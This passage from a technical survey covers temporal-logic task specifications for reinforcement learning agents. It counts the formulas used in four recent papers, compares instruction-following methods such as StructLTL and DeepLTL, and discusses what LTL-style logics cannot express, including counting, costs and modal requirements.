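To combine two automata with "or", the method runs both and accepts if either one passes through accepting states infinitely often. For "and", it also adds one bit that records which automaton has to accept next, and flips the bit whenever that automaton does. The three components of the patrol have two states each, so combining the first two gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, and adding the third gives 2 × 8 × 2 = 32. The hand-made automaton above has four, so the intermediate automata need shrinking. The method can do this after each step because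 it never has to treat the formula as a whole.

The jump for ∃∀Φ is a guess, which an adversary could exploit by waiting until the robot commits to its dock and then pushing it off. In a finite MDP, every run settles in an end component with probability 1, and what can still happen there is fixed. The robot can therefore postpone the jump until it is in a component where it can stay at the dock forever. Automata whose guesses never lower the achievable satisfaction probability in any finite MDP are called "good for MDPs", and De Giacomo and colleagues prove that their construction always produces one.

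This property also explains why "or" needs both automata to run. A smaller automaton that picks one side at the start may pick too early. Suppose the task is ∀∃ mail ∨ ∀∃ desk, and a lift takes the robot to the mail room's floor or the desk's floor with equal probability and then breaks down. If the robot has to choose a side before entering the lift, it succeeds half the time, but it always succeeds if both automata are running.

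The final automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of an LTLf+ formula and singly exponential in the length of a PPLTL+ formula, and these sizes are unavoidable in the worst case. The last step is to build the product MDP and find its accepting end components. Outside these components, the policy maximizes the probability of reaching one. Inside one, it repeatedly takes the shortest path to an accepting state. This policy satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability.

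### Has anyone trained an agent with these logics?

LTLf+ has apparently not yet been used in reinforcement learning. The 2025 construction is for planning, since it computes the end components and the best probabilities from a known model. The paper reports no experiments and leaves an implementation in PRISM, a standard tool for checking probabilistic systems, to future work. The work on solvers, including *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations*, concerns games against an adversary. In reinforcement learning, never-ending tasks are still usually written in LTL. Cloete and colleagues, for example, train agents on both finite and infinite LTL tasks, though their main results table covers only the finite ones.

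There is no obvious obstacle to such an experiment, because eventual discounting needs a Büchi automaton whose nondeterministic choices the agent can learn to make, and the 2025 construction produces one. The patrol task would be a poor test because its automaton is tiny in any logic. A better test would use long prefix formulas, for which building and minimizing each DFA separately might save the agent many memory states.

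## Which formulas do reinforcement learning papers actually use?

Most of the formulas in recent experiments ask an agent to reach some places, often in a given order and often while avoiding others. The next operator X is rare, and past operators don't occur. These findings come from a count of 61 formulas in four papers from 2025 and 2026:

- Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, train one policy that takes the task as an input. They call the method StructLTL.
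- Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, train a separate agent for each formula. Their agents include a simulated quadcopter and a robot arm.
- Brozovich and colleagues train a four-legged robot without building an automaton. A neural network learns to predict whether the run will satisfy the formula.
- *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* plans with a model of the environment that the agent learns as it goes.

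| Paper | Formulas | With F | With G | With U | With X | Largest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackermeier and colleagues | 46 | 40 | 18 | 23 | 0 | 12 goals in order |
| Manganaris and colleagues | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 goals in order, 2 obstacles |
| Brozovich and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 conditions, 6 propositions |
| *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 goals in order |
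| Total | 61 | 54 | 28 | 24 | 7 | |

The 12-goal tasks are randomly generated, so the count of 46 doesn't include them.

These four papers are a small, hand-picked sample, so they can't show how common an operator is in the field as a whole. One paper supplies three quarters of the 61 formulas, and the two papers co-authored by Alessandro Abate together supply 52. All four papers deal with agents that move around and visit places, so the sample contains no formulas about, for example, business processes or dialogue.

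We can also sort the formulas into the Manna–Pnueli classes:

| Class | Formulas | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | G up ∧ G ¬unsafe |
| Guarantee | 33 | ¬red U (green ∧ F yellow) |
| Obligation | 3 | F goal ∧ G ¬obstacle |
| Recurrence | 13 | GF red ∧ GF green ∧ GF yellow |
| Persistence | 9 | FG purple ∧ G ¬yellow |
| Reactivity | 2 | G((door ∨ B) → F A) ∧ FG(vase ∨ crate) |

None of the 61 formulas is finitary, so by the theorem of Yang and colleagues none is PAC-learnable. The 11 persistence and reactivity formulas, all from Jackermeier and colleagues, have no equivalent deterministic Büchi automaton. Manganaris and colleagues state that their method covers only formulas that have one.

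### What each operator is used for

F expresses goals. Nesting puts them in order, as in F(A ∧ F(crate ∧ F B)), and "and" leaves the order open.

U has two uses. The more familiar one is avoiding something until a goal, as in ¬green U yellow. The other is describing an action through its effects. In the warehouse environment of Jackermeier and colleagues, a robot carries crates and vases between regions, and the formula for delivering a vase to region A is

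F(vase ∧ A ∧ (A U (¬vase ∧ A)))

Here vase means the robot is carrying a vase. The robot must be in A with the vase and stay there until it has put the vase down.

G appears in four patterns, and some formulas contain more than one. Twelve formulas have a condition that must always hold, such as G ¬obstacle, twelve contain GF, eleven contain FG, and five contain a response pattern G(a → F b).

X appears only directly before F, as in F(g₁ ∧ XF g₂), where it matters only if the two goals can be true at the same step.

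*Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) lists three more operators that can be defined from the basic ones: weak until, release and strong release. None of the 61 formulas uses them. A task usually requires its goal to be reached, so U is a more natural choice than weak until, which can hold even if the goal is never reached.

Even short formulas can have unexpected meanings. One task for the four-legged robot is

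GF(purple ∧ XF(yellow ∧ XF blue)) ∧ G ¬red

On infinite traces, the first part means the same as GF purple ∧ GF yellow ∧ GF blue, so it doesn't require the robot to patrol in a fixed order. If the robot visits all three places infinitely often, every visit to purple is followed by a later visit to yellow and then a later visit to blue. A robot that goes round in the order purple, blue, yellow therefore satisfies the formula too. The reward favours the intended order, because the robot receives 1 each time it completes the sequence and its progress then resets. In the wrong order, it completes the sequence only once every two rounds.

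Missing brackets can also change a task. Manganaris and colleagues write ¬o₁ U g₁ ∧ XF g₂ for a task with two goals and an obstacle that matters only until the robot reaches g₁. Under the usual precedence rules, U binds more tightly than ∧, so the formula means (¬o₁ U g₁) ∧ XF g₂, which allows the robot to visit g₂ before g₁. If the goals have to come in order, the formula should be ¬o₁ U (g₁ ∧ XF g₂).

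Conditions can also interact. One task of Jackermeier and colleagues is

G((green ∨ yellow) → F red) ∧ FG(green ∨ purple)

The robot can settle only in purple. The second part, taken alone, would also let it settle in green, but every visit to green must have a later visit to red, and the zones don't overlap, so the robot would have to leave green. The formula is a reactivity formula over all possible label sets, but in this environment it is equivalent to a persistence formula.

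### Common fragments of LTL

Researchers often use only part of LTL, and four such fragments recur.

**Syntactically co-safe LTL** allows negation only in front of propositions and leaves out G:

φ ::= ⊤ | p | ¬p | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | F φ | φ U φ

Every formula in the co-safe fragment is a guarantee property, and all 33 guarantee formulas in the sample fit its grammar once "if … then" is rewritten with "or". Jackermeier and colleagues also call co-safe tasks "finite-horizon". The fragment excludes "never", so it can't express F coffee ∧ G ¬wet. The nearest co-safe task is the reach-avoid formula ¬wet U coffee. LTLf doesn't need this restriction because every trace ends.

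**Safety LTL** is the mirror image. It leaves out F and U, and has G and weak until instead:

φ ::= ⊤ | p | ¬p | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | G φ | φ W φ

A formula in this fragment can't require the agent to achieve anything, so designers usually combine it with a reward or a goal. Its main use is in shielding, which blocks actions that could lead to a violation. A shield can work as follows:

1. Build a DFA that detects prefixes that refute the formula.
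2. Pair it with a model of the environment.
3. Start with all pairs where no violation has occurred, and remove those where every action might lead outside the set. Repeat until nothing changes.
4. During the run, block every action that might lead outside the remaining set.

The third step is needed because the shield may have to act before the last moment. If the office robot is rolling down a ramp towards the stairwell and can't brake, it has no safe action left, so the shield has to keep it off the ramp. Manganaris and colleagues note that shields typically need known dynamics or a discrete abstraction of the environment.

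In Manganaris and colleagues' method, the agent learns a substitute for the shield. For each automaton state, the method identifies the events that would make the task impossible. For ¬obstacle U goal, the obstacle is forbidden in the starting state and allowed once the robot has reached the goal. The agent learns to predict the worst future safety value after each action, and chooses the most rewarding action among those it predicts to be safe. Its success rate on the tasks with an obstacle was between 60 and 100 per cent. Two earlier methods, one that ends the episode at a violation and one that gives a penalty of 1,000 for every unsafe step, reached at most 15 per cent. When they made their agent predict a discounted sum of violations instead of the worst value, its success rate on tasks with safety conditions fell from 75 to 5 per cent. The learned filter can still make mistakes, especially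 early in training, so it doesn't provide a shield's guarantee.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* tests a simpler filter, which covers only the next step. If the learned model predicts too high a probability that the chosen action will cause a violation on that step, the agent takes its second choice. As described, the filter doesn't check the second choice. After 40 training episodes, the agent had made 18.7 violations on average, compared with 21.5 without the filter. Both standard deviations are about 2.6, so this is weak evidence that the filter helps.

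**Reach-avoid sequences** are lists of pairs, each with a condition to reach and a condition to avoid in the meantime. Both are Boolean formulas b over the propositions:

σ ::= (b, b) | (b, b); σ

The sequence (mail, wet); (desk, stairs) means "reach the mail room without getting wet, then reach the desk without touching the stairs". In LTL this is

¬wet U (mail ∧ X(¬stairs U desk))

with a small difference if mail and wet can be true at the same step, since the formula allows this and a reach-avoid method may not. The fragment leaves out any choice between orders, conditions that span several steps of the sequence, and anything that must happen "whenever" something else does. Software can make up for some of this by translating a formula into several sequences.

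**SPECTRL** is a small language for reinforcement learning tasks that Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani introduced in 2019. It describes finite runs and has four constructs:

φ ::= achieve b | φ ensuring b | φ; φ | φ or φ

Here "achieve b" means F b, and the semicolon splits the run into two consecutive parts that share no step. "Ensuring b" requires b to hold at every step of its part. For example, `(achieve mail ensuring ¬wet); achieve desk` means the same as the LTLf formula `¬wet U (mail ∧ ¬wet ∧ XF desk)`, where the X keeps the two parts from sharing a step. A designer can't negate a task or directly write "coffee follows every request".

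### Benchmarks for instruction following

Some agents have to carry out formulas that they have never seen. Four methods for this task differ mainly in what the policy receives as input:

| Method | What the policy receives | Infinite tasks? | Success rate on visiting four zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action (2021) | the formula's syntax tree | no | 0.35 |
| DeepLTL (2025) | a sequence of sets of label sets | yes | 0.78 |
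| GenZ-LTL | only the current reach-avoid step | yes | 0.51 |
| StructLTL (2026) | a sequence of Boolean formulas | yes | 0.92 |

The success rates come from Jackermeier and colleagues, who developed StructLTL and trained all four methods themselves.

LTL2Action updates the formula after every step, a technique called progression. If the task is F(red ∧ F green) and the agent reaches red, what remains is F green. When the agent then reaches green, the formula becomes ⊤ and the agent receives a reward. A task like GF red never becomes ⊤, because visiting red leaves GF red still to do, so the agent never receives a positive reward for it. LTL2Action therefore handles only co-safe tasks. LTL2Action also has to learn what U and F mean from the syntax tree, so Jackermeier and colleagues had to include varied formulas from the start of its training. These had the form ¬a U ((b ∨ c) ∧ …), with more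 nesting in later stages.

The other three methods work with the formula's automaton. StructLTL processes a new formula as follows:

1. It translates the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton.
2. It searches the automaton for paths that lead to a cycle with an accepting state.
3. It turns each transition on a path into a pair of Boolean formulas, one for the label sets that make progress and one for those to avoid. An algorithm from circuit design keeps these short. For example, with the propositions a, b, c and d, it replaces the four label sets {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d} with a ∧ ¬c.
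4. It estimates the agent's chance of success on each path and gives the policy the most promising one.

The policy therefore never receives an LTL formula. During training, it receives only reach-avoid sequences of one or two steps and "stay" tasks, which require a condition to hold for 30 or 60 steps. Training has seven stages of increasing difficulty, starting with a single place to reach. After training, the policy did better than the other methods on chains of up to 12 goals.

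The navigation environment is a variant of ZoneEnv, which the LTL2Action paper introduced. It has eight circular zones in four colours, and the agent senses them with lidar. Jackermeier and colleagues change it so that all green zones disappear when the agent first enters a purple one. The task F purple ∧ F green does not specify an order, but the agent must visit green first to succeed. GenZ-LTL, which considers only the current step, succeeds 51 per cent of the time, about what an agent would achieve by choosing the order at random. DeepLTL reaches 90 per cent and StructLTL 95.

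In the warehouse, several propositions can be true at once, for example when the robot stands in region A with a crate and a vase. In one experiment, the policies trained on combinations of at most two propositions and then had to make three true at once. StructLTL's success rates on the six test formulas ranged from 0.77 to 0.97, and DeepLTL's from 0.04 to 0.78.

These benchmarks test whether a policy can combine familiar goals in new ways, but not whether it can handle long formulas in which many requirements are open at once. The largest conjunction of separate goals in the sample is F purple ∧ F green ∧ F yellow ∧ F red, whose DFA has 16 states.

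### The logic a paper names and the task it scores

All four papers say that they use LTL, but their experiments run for a limited number of steps:

| Paper | Restriction in the method or theory | What the experiments score |
|---|---|---|
| Jackermeier and colleagues | none on the formula | success within the episode, or visits to accepting states in 1,000 steps |
| Manganaris and colleagues | a deterministic Büchi automaton must exist | satisfaction over 1,000 steps, or one safe loop for the endless task |
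| Brozovich and colleagues | a run succeeds once it reaches an accepting state | number of completed rounds in 675 or 750 steps |
| *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* | none on the formula | success rate, or visits to accepting states |

Yang and colleagues described several ways around their impossibility result: use a finitary objective, accept a best-effort guarantee, assume more knowledge of the environment, or replace LTL with a similar logic. The experiments in all four papers use finitary objectives. "Reach the goal within 1,000 steps" is finitary, although F goal is not. Each paper's results are therefore evidence about the finitary version, even if its theory covers more than that.

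For goals that never end, the formula can differ greatly from what the experiment measures. Manganaris and colleagues define an endless task as GF(g₁ ∧ XF g₂) ∧ G ¬o₁. They count a run as a success if the robot stays safe and completes the loop at least once in 1,000 steps, so the experiment measures F(g₁ ∧ XF g₂) ∧ G ¬o₁ on a finite trace. The trained agents succeeded in 63 to 83 per cent of runs, depending on the robot. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* lists G up ∧ GF g₁ ∧ G ¬a among its finite-horizon tasks and reports a satisfaction probability of 100 per cent, although no finite run can show whether a GF goal is met.

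Jackermeier and colleagues follow standard practice in reporting average visits to accepting states, but these averages are not satisfaction probabilities. For FG red, the count is roughly the number of steps the agent spends in red after committing to stay there. StructLTL's average of 646 out of 1,000 could mean that the agent always settles at about step 354, or that it settles at once in 65 per cent of runs and fails in the others. For GF tasks, a fast but risky policy can get a higher average than a slow and safe one, as in the earlier choice between the ramp and the corridor.

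The logic and the test match more closely when a paper uses finite traces from the start. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives each agent in a game its own LTLf formula and a required probability of satisfying it. In a pursuit game, one objective is F breach ∧ G ¬collision, where breach means that the intruder gets through. The reward at the end of the episode is 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise, so without discounting the expected reward equals the satisfaction probability.

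### Why X is rare

The operator X refers to the next step, whose length depends on the controller's decision rate. The four-legged robot of Brozovich and colleagues makes five decisions per second, so X dock would mean "at the dock 0.2 seconds from now". Doubling the rate would change that to 0.1 seconds. "Coffee within ten seconds of a request" needs X's nested up to 50 deep at the first rate and 100 at the second.

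Formulas without X don't have this problem, because repeating any label set in the trace several times in a row doesn't change their truth value. This property is called stutter invariance. A robot that spends three steps in the mail room instead of one satisfies the same X-free formulas if the rest of the trace stays the same. Peled and Wilke proved in 1997 that every stutter-invariant LTL property can be written without X.

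Some formulas with X are also stutter-invariant. The delivery formula from the warehouse could instead be

F(vase ∧ A ∧ X(¬vase ∧ A))

This formula is true when the robot has the vase at one step and doesn't have it at the next, and is in A at both steps. It is equivalent to the version with U, because a robot that stays in A from a step with the vase until a step without it must let go between two neighbouring steps. The version with U makes it easier to see that the length of a step doesn't matter.

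F(mail ∧ XF desk) is not stutter-invariant. If mail and desk are both true at a hatch, one step there doesn't satisfy the formula on its own, but two consecutive steps do. A controller that makes decisions twice as often can therefore turn a failure into a success, even if the agent moves in the same way.

Whether a run satisfies a formula without X can still depend on the step length, because the labelling function is evaluated only at the states where steps occur. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and makes five decisions per second travels 20 centimetres between decisions, so it can cross a 10-centimetre strip of water without wet ever being true. An episode cap of 1,000 steps also adds a deadline that doesn't appear in the formula, and a faster controller reaches it in fewer seconds.

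### Are the formulas simple because automata are expensive?

Adalat and colleagues write that temporal objectives in practice are "often simple and avoid deep temporal nesting", so existing tools can build their automata in milliseconds, and they conclude that the doubly exponential worst case need not be a bottleneck. Brindise and colleagues also observe that practical examples are typically simple, such as reach-avoid tasks, but they find this unsurprising because building automata is computationally intensive and the learning guarantees depend on having enough samples.

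The timings that Jackermeier and colleagues report support the first view for sequences of goals. Building the automaton took 354 milliseconds for tasks of depth 2 and 421 milliseconds for tasks of depth 12, and it is done only once per task. But sequences are an easy case, because the automaton needs only about one state per goal. If 12 goals can be reached in any order, a DFA needs 2¹² = 4,096 states, and there are 12! ≈ 479 million possible orders. A method that lists every path through the automaton would fail on this task long before the translation became a problem. No task in the sample has more than four unordered goals, which have 24 possible orders, so the sample can't settle the question.

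Sparse rewards are another reason to keep formulas short. On a task with three goals in order, the agent in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* converged after 75 training episodes when it received extra rewards for progress through the automaton. Without them, it satisfied the formula 6 per cent of the time after 75 episodes and took 175 to converge. The environment was a grid of 100 cells, and the automaton was tiny and took almost no computation to build.

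### Comparison with robot mission patterns

In 2019 Menghi and colleagues published a catalogue of 22 mission patterns for mobile robots, each with a template in temporal logic. The patterns cover visiting places, patrolling, avoidance and reacting to events. They were drawn from mission requirements in the robotics literature, so they reflect what people ask of robots more directly than benchmark formulas do.

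| Kind of pattern | In the catalogue | In the 61 formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting | any order, in sequence, in strict order, equally often | any order and in sequence |
| Patrolling | the same variants, repeated forever | any order, and in sequence (which means the same on infinite traces) |
| Avoidance | always, before an event, after an event, or with a limit on the number of visits | always and before an event |
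| Reaction | at the same step, at the next step, or eventually | eventually |
| Staying somewhere forever | no pattern of its own | 11 formulas |

The patterns missing from the sample are mostly those that need X or some counting. "React at the next step" is G(a → X b), and "visit the restricted area at most twice" is

¬F(area ∧ XF(area ∧ XF area))

Strictly, this formula limits the number of steps spent in the area, so a robot that makes one visit lasting three steps violates it. To count visits, the formula has to register each entry, for example by requiring the robot to have left the area in between:

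¬F(area ∧ F(¬area ∧ F(area ∧ F(¬area ∧ F area))))

The catalogue's ordered patrol does enforce the order that the formula of Brozovich and colleagues leaves open. For the mail room and the desk, one way to write it is

GF mail ∧ GF desk ∧ (¬desk U mail) ∧ G(desk → X(¬desk U mail))

The last part forbids a second step at the desk before the robot has returned to the mail room, even if the robot never left the desk. A robot with a faster controller could therefore violate it without moving any differently. Replacing desk → X(¬desk U mail) with desk → (desk U (¬desk U mail)) lets the robot stay at the desk for any number of steps before leaving.

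## What can these logics not express?

Suppose that three versions of the office robot each have one cup of coffee to deliver. The first delivers it, the second carries it to the customer's door and stops, and the third never leaves its dock. F coffee has the value 1 for the first robot and 0 for the other two, so it does not distinguish the second robot from the third. No other formula can rank all three robots either. Each robot produces a single run, and a formula is either true or false on that run, so at least two robots must tie.

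### Near misses and costs

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) states this for any three policies when the policies and the environment are deterministic. Its formulas can refer to every individual transition of the environment, so better detectors don't help. Discounted truth doesn't help either, because F_λ coffee only measures how long the coffee takes to arrive and is 0 if it never does.

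Giving each of several formulas its own reward can distinguish the three versions of the robot. If the robot receives 1 for F coffee and 0.3 for F door at the end of its run, the versions earn 1.3 for satisfying both formulas, 0.3 for satisfying only F door, and 0 for satisfying neither. Thiébaux and colleagues describe a care robot with separate rewards for making sure that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, for visiting the rooms of a ward in order, and for each request it answers in time. Such a robot can skip a minor task to keep the pill on schedule.

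The designer then has to choose the reward values, and partial credit can lead the robot away from the task. Suppose one customer's door is always locked, so the robot can reach it but never deliver. A second customer's coffee arrives with probability p, and the robot earns nothing if it doesn't. The expected reward is 0.3 for going to the locked door and 1.3p for trying the second customer. If p is below 0.23, the robot goes to the locked door, even though only the second delivery could succeed.

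A formula also can't weigh success against cost. Suppose one route satisfies the formula with probability 0.99 and uses 100 units of energy, and another satisfies it with probability 0.98 and uses 10. Maximizing the satisfaction probability selects the first route, despite the extra energy. A proposition such as over_budget can limit the robot's energy use, but then every run within the budget counts the same. The usual solution is to keep the satisfaction probability and the expected cost as separate numbers and add a rule for combining them, which is a form of multi-objective reinforcement learning.

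| Rule | Better route |
|---|---|
| highest satisfaction probability, with cost as a tie-breaker | the first |
| lowest cost with a satisfaction probability of at least 0.95 | the second |
| highest value of w × probability − cost | the first only if w is above 9,000 |

Under the second rule, the best policy may have to choose at random. If the required satisfaction probability is 0.985, a robot that always takes the same route must take the first, at a cost of 100. A robot that picks a route by tossing a coin also has a satisfaction probability of 0.985, but its expected cost is 55. For the first rule, Subramani and colleagues point out that some rankings with tie-breakers of this kind do not correspond to any single score, so an algorithm that maximizes one number cannot follow them exactly.

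### Numbers and objects

A proposition is true or false, so a formula can't contain a weight, a distance or a name. Suppose a warehouse robot must go to within a distance r of a shelf and pick up the parcel with the ID H123, but only if the parcel weighs less than 10 units. To express this in LTLf, the designer must define a proposition and write the code that evaluates it, then write new code for a task with another parcel.

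LTLf modulo theories replaces each proposition with a first-order condition on the current data, such as weight < 10. A "theory" fixes what symbols like + and < mean, for example as arithmetic on real numbers. A program called an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") can then check the conditions. For a car in a car park, "pass the checkpoint, then reach the point (a, b)" becomes

F((x + 0.2)² + (y + 0.08)² < 0.03² ∧ XF((x − a)² + (y − b)² < 0.03²))

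where x and y are the car's coordinates and 0.03 is the permitted distance from each point.

The full logic also has a lookahead operator, which refers to a variable's value at the next step. With it, a designer can require the battery to lose at most 2 per cent per step. But no algorithm can decide in general whether a formula with this operator is satisfiable. If the theory is decidable, a search will find a satisfying trace when one exists, but it may run forever when none does.

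*Do It for HER* therefore uses the fragment without lookahead. The fragment's formulas become DFAs as described above, with a new proposition for each first-order condition. At every step, the solver checks which conditions are true in the current state, replacing the labelling function. With enough hand-written detectors, a designer could therefore express in LTLf anything that the fragment can express, but the fragment makes those detectors unnecessary for data that the theory covers.

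It also makes the tolerances visible. The hardest parking tasks require the car to reach a spot at the right angle, under the condition

|x − a| + 0.2|y − b| + 0.02|α − c| + 0.02|β − d| < 0.0144

where α and β are the sine and cosine of the car's angle, c = 0 and d = 1. From this we can calculate that a car exactly on the spot may still be about 33 degrees askew and count as parked. A proposition called parked would hide that.

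The new propositions are logically independent, even if the conditions they replace are not. F(x < 1 ∧ ¬(x < 2)) is unsatisfiable, but its translation, F(A ∧ ¬B), is satisfiable, so a check of the translated formula would miss the contradiction. The truth value on any real run is still correct, because the solver never reports A without B. The automaton can also have unnecessary states. In the hardest parking task, the car must pass two checkpoints in either order and then park. The smallest DFA for the translated formula has six states, including one for a car that has passed both checkpoints in the same step, which is impossible because they are too far apart.

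The fragment leaves two gaps. The first is lookahead, which *Do It for HER* argues is neither natural nor useful for rewards, though the limit on battery use seems natural enough. A designer can express that limit without lookahead by storing the previous battery level in the state. The second is that the logic allows "for some person" only inside a condition on a single step, so it can't directly express "whoever asks for coffee gets it", where the request and the delivery must involve the same person. If there are ten known people, the designer can write a response formula for each, but with arbitrary visitors the state has to record who is waiting.

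### Hindsight with numbers

The numbers in the formula also make it easy to relabel failed runs with new goals, a technique called hindsight experience replay. If the car is meant to stop at (0.2, 0.08) but stops at (0.1, 0.05), the algorithm only has to change a and b to match, whereas a proposition such as at_goal contains no number to change. Combined with copying runs for every memory state of the DFA, this gives two artificial runs per memory state, or 12 for a DFA with six.

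*Do It for HER* tests copying and relabelling, separately and together, on four parking tasks with 20 training runs each:

| After the start, the car must | How the methods compare |
|---|---|
| pass one checkpoint, then reach a position | copying alone is about as good as the best method |
| pass two checkpoints in any order, then reach a position | the same |
| pass one checkpoint, then park at the right angle | copying alone falls behind the methods that relabel |
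| pass two checkpoints in any order, then park at the right angle | only copying and relabelling together succeed |

Copying helps when the automaton has more stages, and relabelling helps when the goal is hard to find by chance. No method had the best success rate on all three tasks with a simulated two-joint arm, though combining copying and relabelling led to faster learning on the two easier tasks.

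All the methods used the same formulas, so the experiments show how to cope with sparse rewards but don't test whether the richer logic makes tasks easier to specify. The experiments also used only arithmetic on real numbers. The paper mentions parcel IDs and databases as motivation but does not test them.

### Counting without a bound

No LTLf, LDLf or PPLTL formula can require the robot to deliver as many parcels as it picks up if the number of parcels is unbounded, because each formula has an equivalent DFA with finitely many states. If the DFA has 1,000 states, at least two of the 1,001 possible pickup counts from 0 to 1,000, say 412 and 730, lead to the same state. After 412 deliveries, the DFA either accepts both runs or rejects both, although only the first has equal numbers of pickups and deliveries.

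The limit does not apply if the environment state already includes the robot's load, because "load = 0" is then a condition on a single step. The designer has moved the count from the automaton into the environment state.

Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, instead give the reward machine a stack, which is a list of symbols where the machine can read and change only the top one. At each step, the machine uses the current labels, its memory state and the top symbol to choose a new memory state, a reward and the symbols that replace the top one. For the parcels, the machine adds a symbol at each pickup and removes one at each delivery, so the numbers of pickups and deliveries match when the stack is empty.

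A stack can also record the order of events. In their maze task, the agent must find a treasure and return to the exit by retracing its route. On the way in, the machine adds each move to the stack. On the way back, each move must be the opposite of the one on top of the stack, which the machine then removes.

| Move | Stack after the move, top first |
|---|---|
| up | up |
| up | up, up |
| right, to the treasure | right, up, up |
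| left | up, up |
| down | up |
| down, to the exit | empty |

An agent whose policy depends on the whole stack has far too much to learn, since four directions give about 1.5 trillion possible stacks of up to 20 moves. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also consider policies that see only the top k symbols. With k = 1, the policy sees either one of the four directions or an empty stack. This is enough in the maze, because the top symbol determines the next move back.

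Their test for whether the top k symbols are enough requires that states with the same top k symbols, machine state and position always have the same value and the same best actions. Requiring equal values is stricter than necessary, because the proof needs only the best actions to agree. In the maze, if the reward comes at the exit and the agent discounts it, a longer stack means a longer way to the exit and a lower value. The maze would then fail the test even though the top symbol is enough.

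The main alternative is the counting reward automaton, proposed by Bester and colleagues in 2024, which uses counters instead of a stack. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so these machines are more expressive than machines with a single stack. For example, matching coffee pickups with coffee deliveries and letter pickups with letter deliveries, in any order, requires two counters and can't be done with one stack. But storing a route in a counter is awkward. The machine has to encode the moves as digits of a base-4 number, which can be as large as a trillion for 20 moves, while each transition can add only a fixed amount.

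The experiments compare the two machines and the two kinds of policy:

- In a task from the 2024 paper, the agent visits a cell A until a B appears there, which happens with probability ½ at each visit, and must then visit C as often as it visited A. The agent that saw only the top of the stack did about as well as the best counter agent. The one that saw the whole stack improved only late in training.
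- In mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells, the agent that saw only the top symbol learned all three. The agent that saw the whole stack learned only the smallest. One counter agent also learned only the smallest and the other learned none, partly because their long calculations used up the time allowed for each episode.
- In a continuous environment, the agent had to touch eight balls and then repeat their types (odd or even) in reverse order. With the stack, it learned the task on both maps. An agent with a recurrent neural network, which has to work out for itself what to remember, made some progress on the smaller map and none on the larger.

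Episodes in all of these tasks are finite, so a finite machine would be enough in principle. In the first task, the agent visits A more than ten times in only about one episode in a thousand, so a machine that counts to ten would nearly always be right. In the third, the stack never holds more than eight symbols, so only 511 different stacks are possible. The experiments instead support a practical advantage, which is that the policy can ignore most of the memory. A finite machine for the large mazes would be enormous.

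The designer has to write the stack machine by hand or derive it from a grammar, which is less convenient than writing a formula. The machine can run alongside the DFA of an ordinary formula such as G ¬wet, so only the part of the task that needs unbounded counting requires this work.

### One run at a time

A formula is true or false of a single run, so it can't express what a robot could have done instead. Suppose a robot should always be able to return to its dock, and it enters an archive room and stays there. It has broken this rule if the door locked behind it, but not if the door still opens. The trace is the same in both cases, so any given formula is either true in both or false in both. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, and proved that ordinary rewards cannot express some of them either.

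A designer who knows the map can label the states from which the dock is reachable as way_back and use the formula G way_back. But the labelling function then depends on knowledge of how the environment works, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary. Branching-time logics such as computation tree logic can directly express the requirement that the dock always be reachable, as "at every point, some continuation leads to the dock". Checking this still requires a model of the environment or a learned substitute.

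A formula also can't say how often something should happen across runs. Imagine a security robot that can patrol one of two corridors each night, and a thief who learns its habits. The designer wants the robot to choose each corridor half of the time. Suppose an objective gives the two runs the scores f₁ and f₂, and the robot picks the first corridor with probability x. Its expected score is

x f₁ + (1 − x) f₂

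This is a straight line in x, so it is highest at one of the ends or the same everywhere, and no choice of scores makes tossing a coin better than both fixed habits. Satisfaction probability is the case where the scores are 0 and 1. GLTL and discounted LTL have the same limit because they also average a score per run.

For the same reason, no score per run can express "succeed with probability at least 0.5, and beyond that it doesn't matter". The average score would have to be flat above 0.5 and lower below it, but it is linear in the probability of success. Subramani and colleagues express this goal by applying a function to the average, which gives 1 if the probability is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This gives a learning algorithm little guidance, since a policy that succeeds 49 per cent of the time scores the same as one that never succeeds. For the patrol, a designer can add a bonus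 for randomness in the robot's choices.

It is debatable whether such goals are reasonable. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, if there are finitely many possible runs, any ranking that cannot be expressed by scoring each run breaks one of two principles of rational choice. The threshold goal breaks independence, the principle that mixing the same alternative into two options should not change which is better. Under this goal, certain success is better than certain failure. But if each is replaced by a 60 per cent chance of failure and a 40 per cent chance of the original, the success probabilities are 0.4 and 0, both below the threshold, and the preference disappears. The security robot's goal is easier to justify, because the thief reacts to the robot's habits over many nights and the score of one night leaves this out.

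### How the objective languages compare

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 languages for stating objectives, which gives 289 ordered pairs. They count one language as able to express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They consider only memoryless policies.

LTL can express a ranking that discounted rewards cannot. Suppose the robot starts at home and follows a policy that leaves permanently with probability α at each step. The last two columns below use a reward of 1 for every step at home.

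| α | Probability of G home | Average reward | Discounted return, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 9.91 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 5.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

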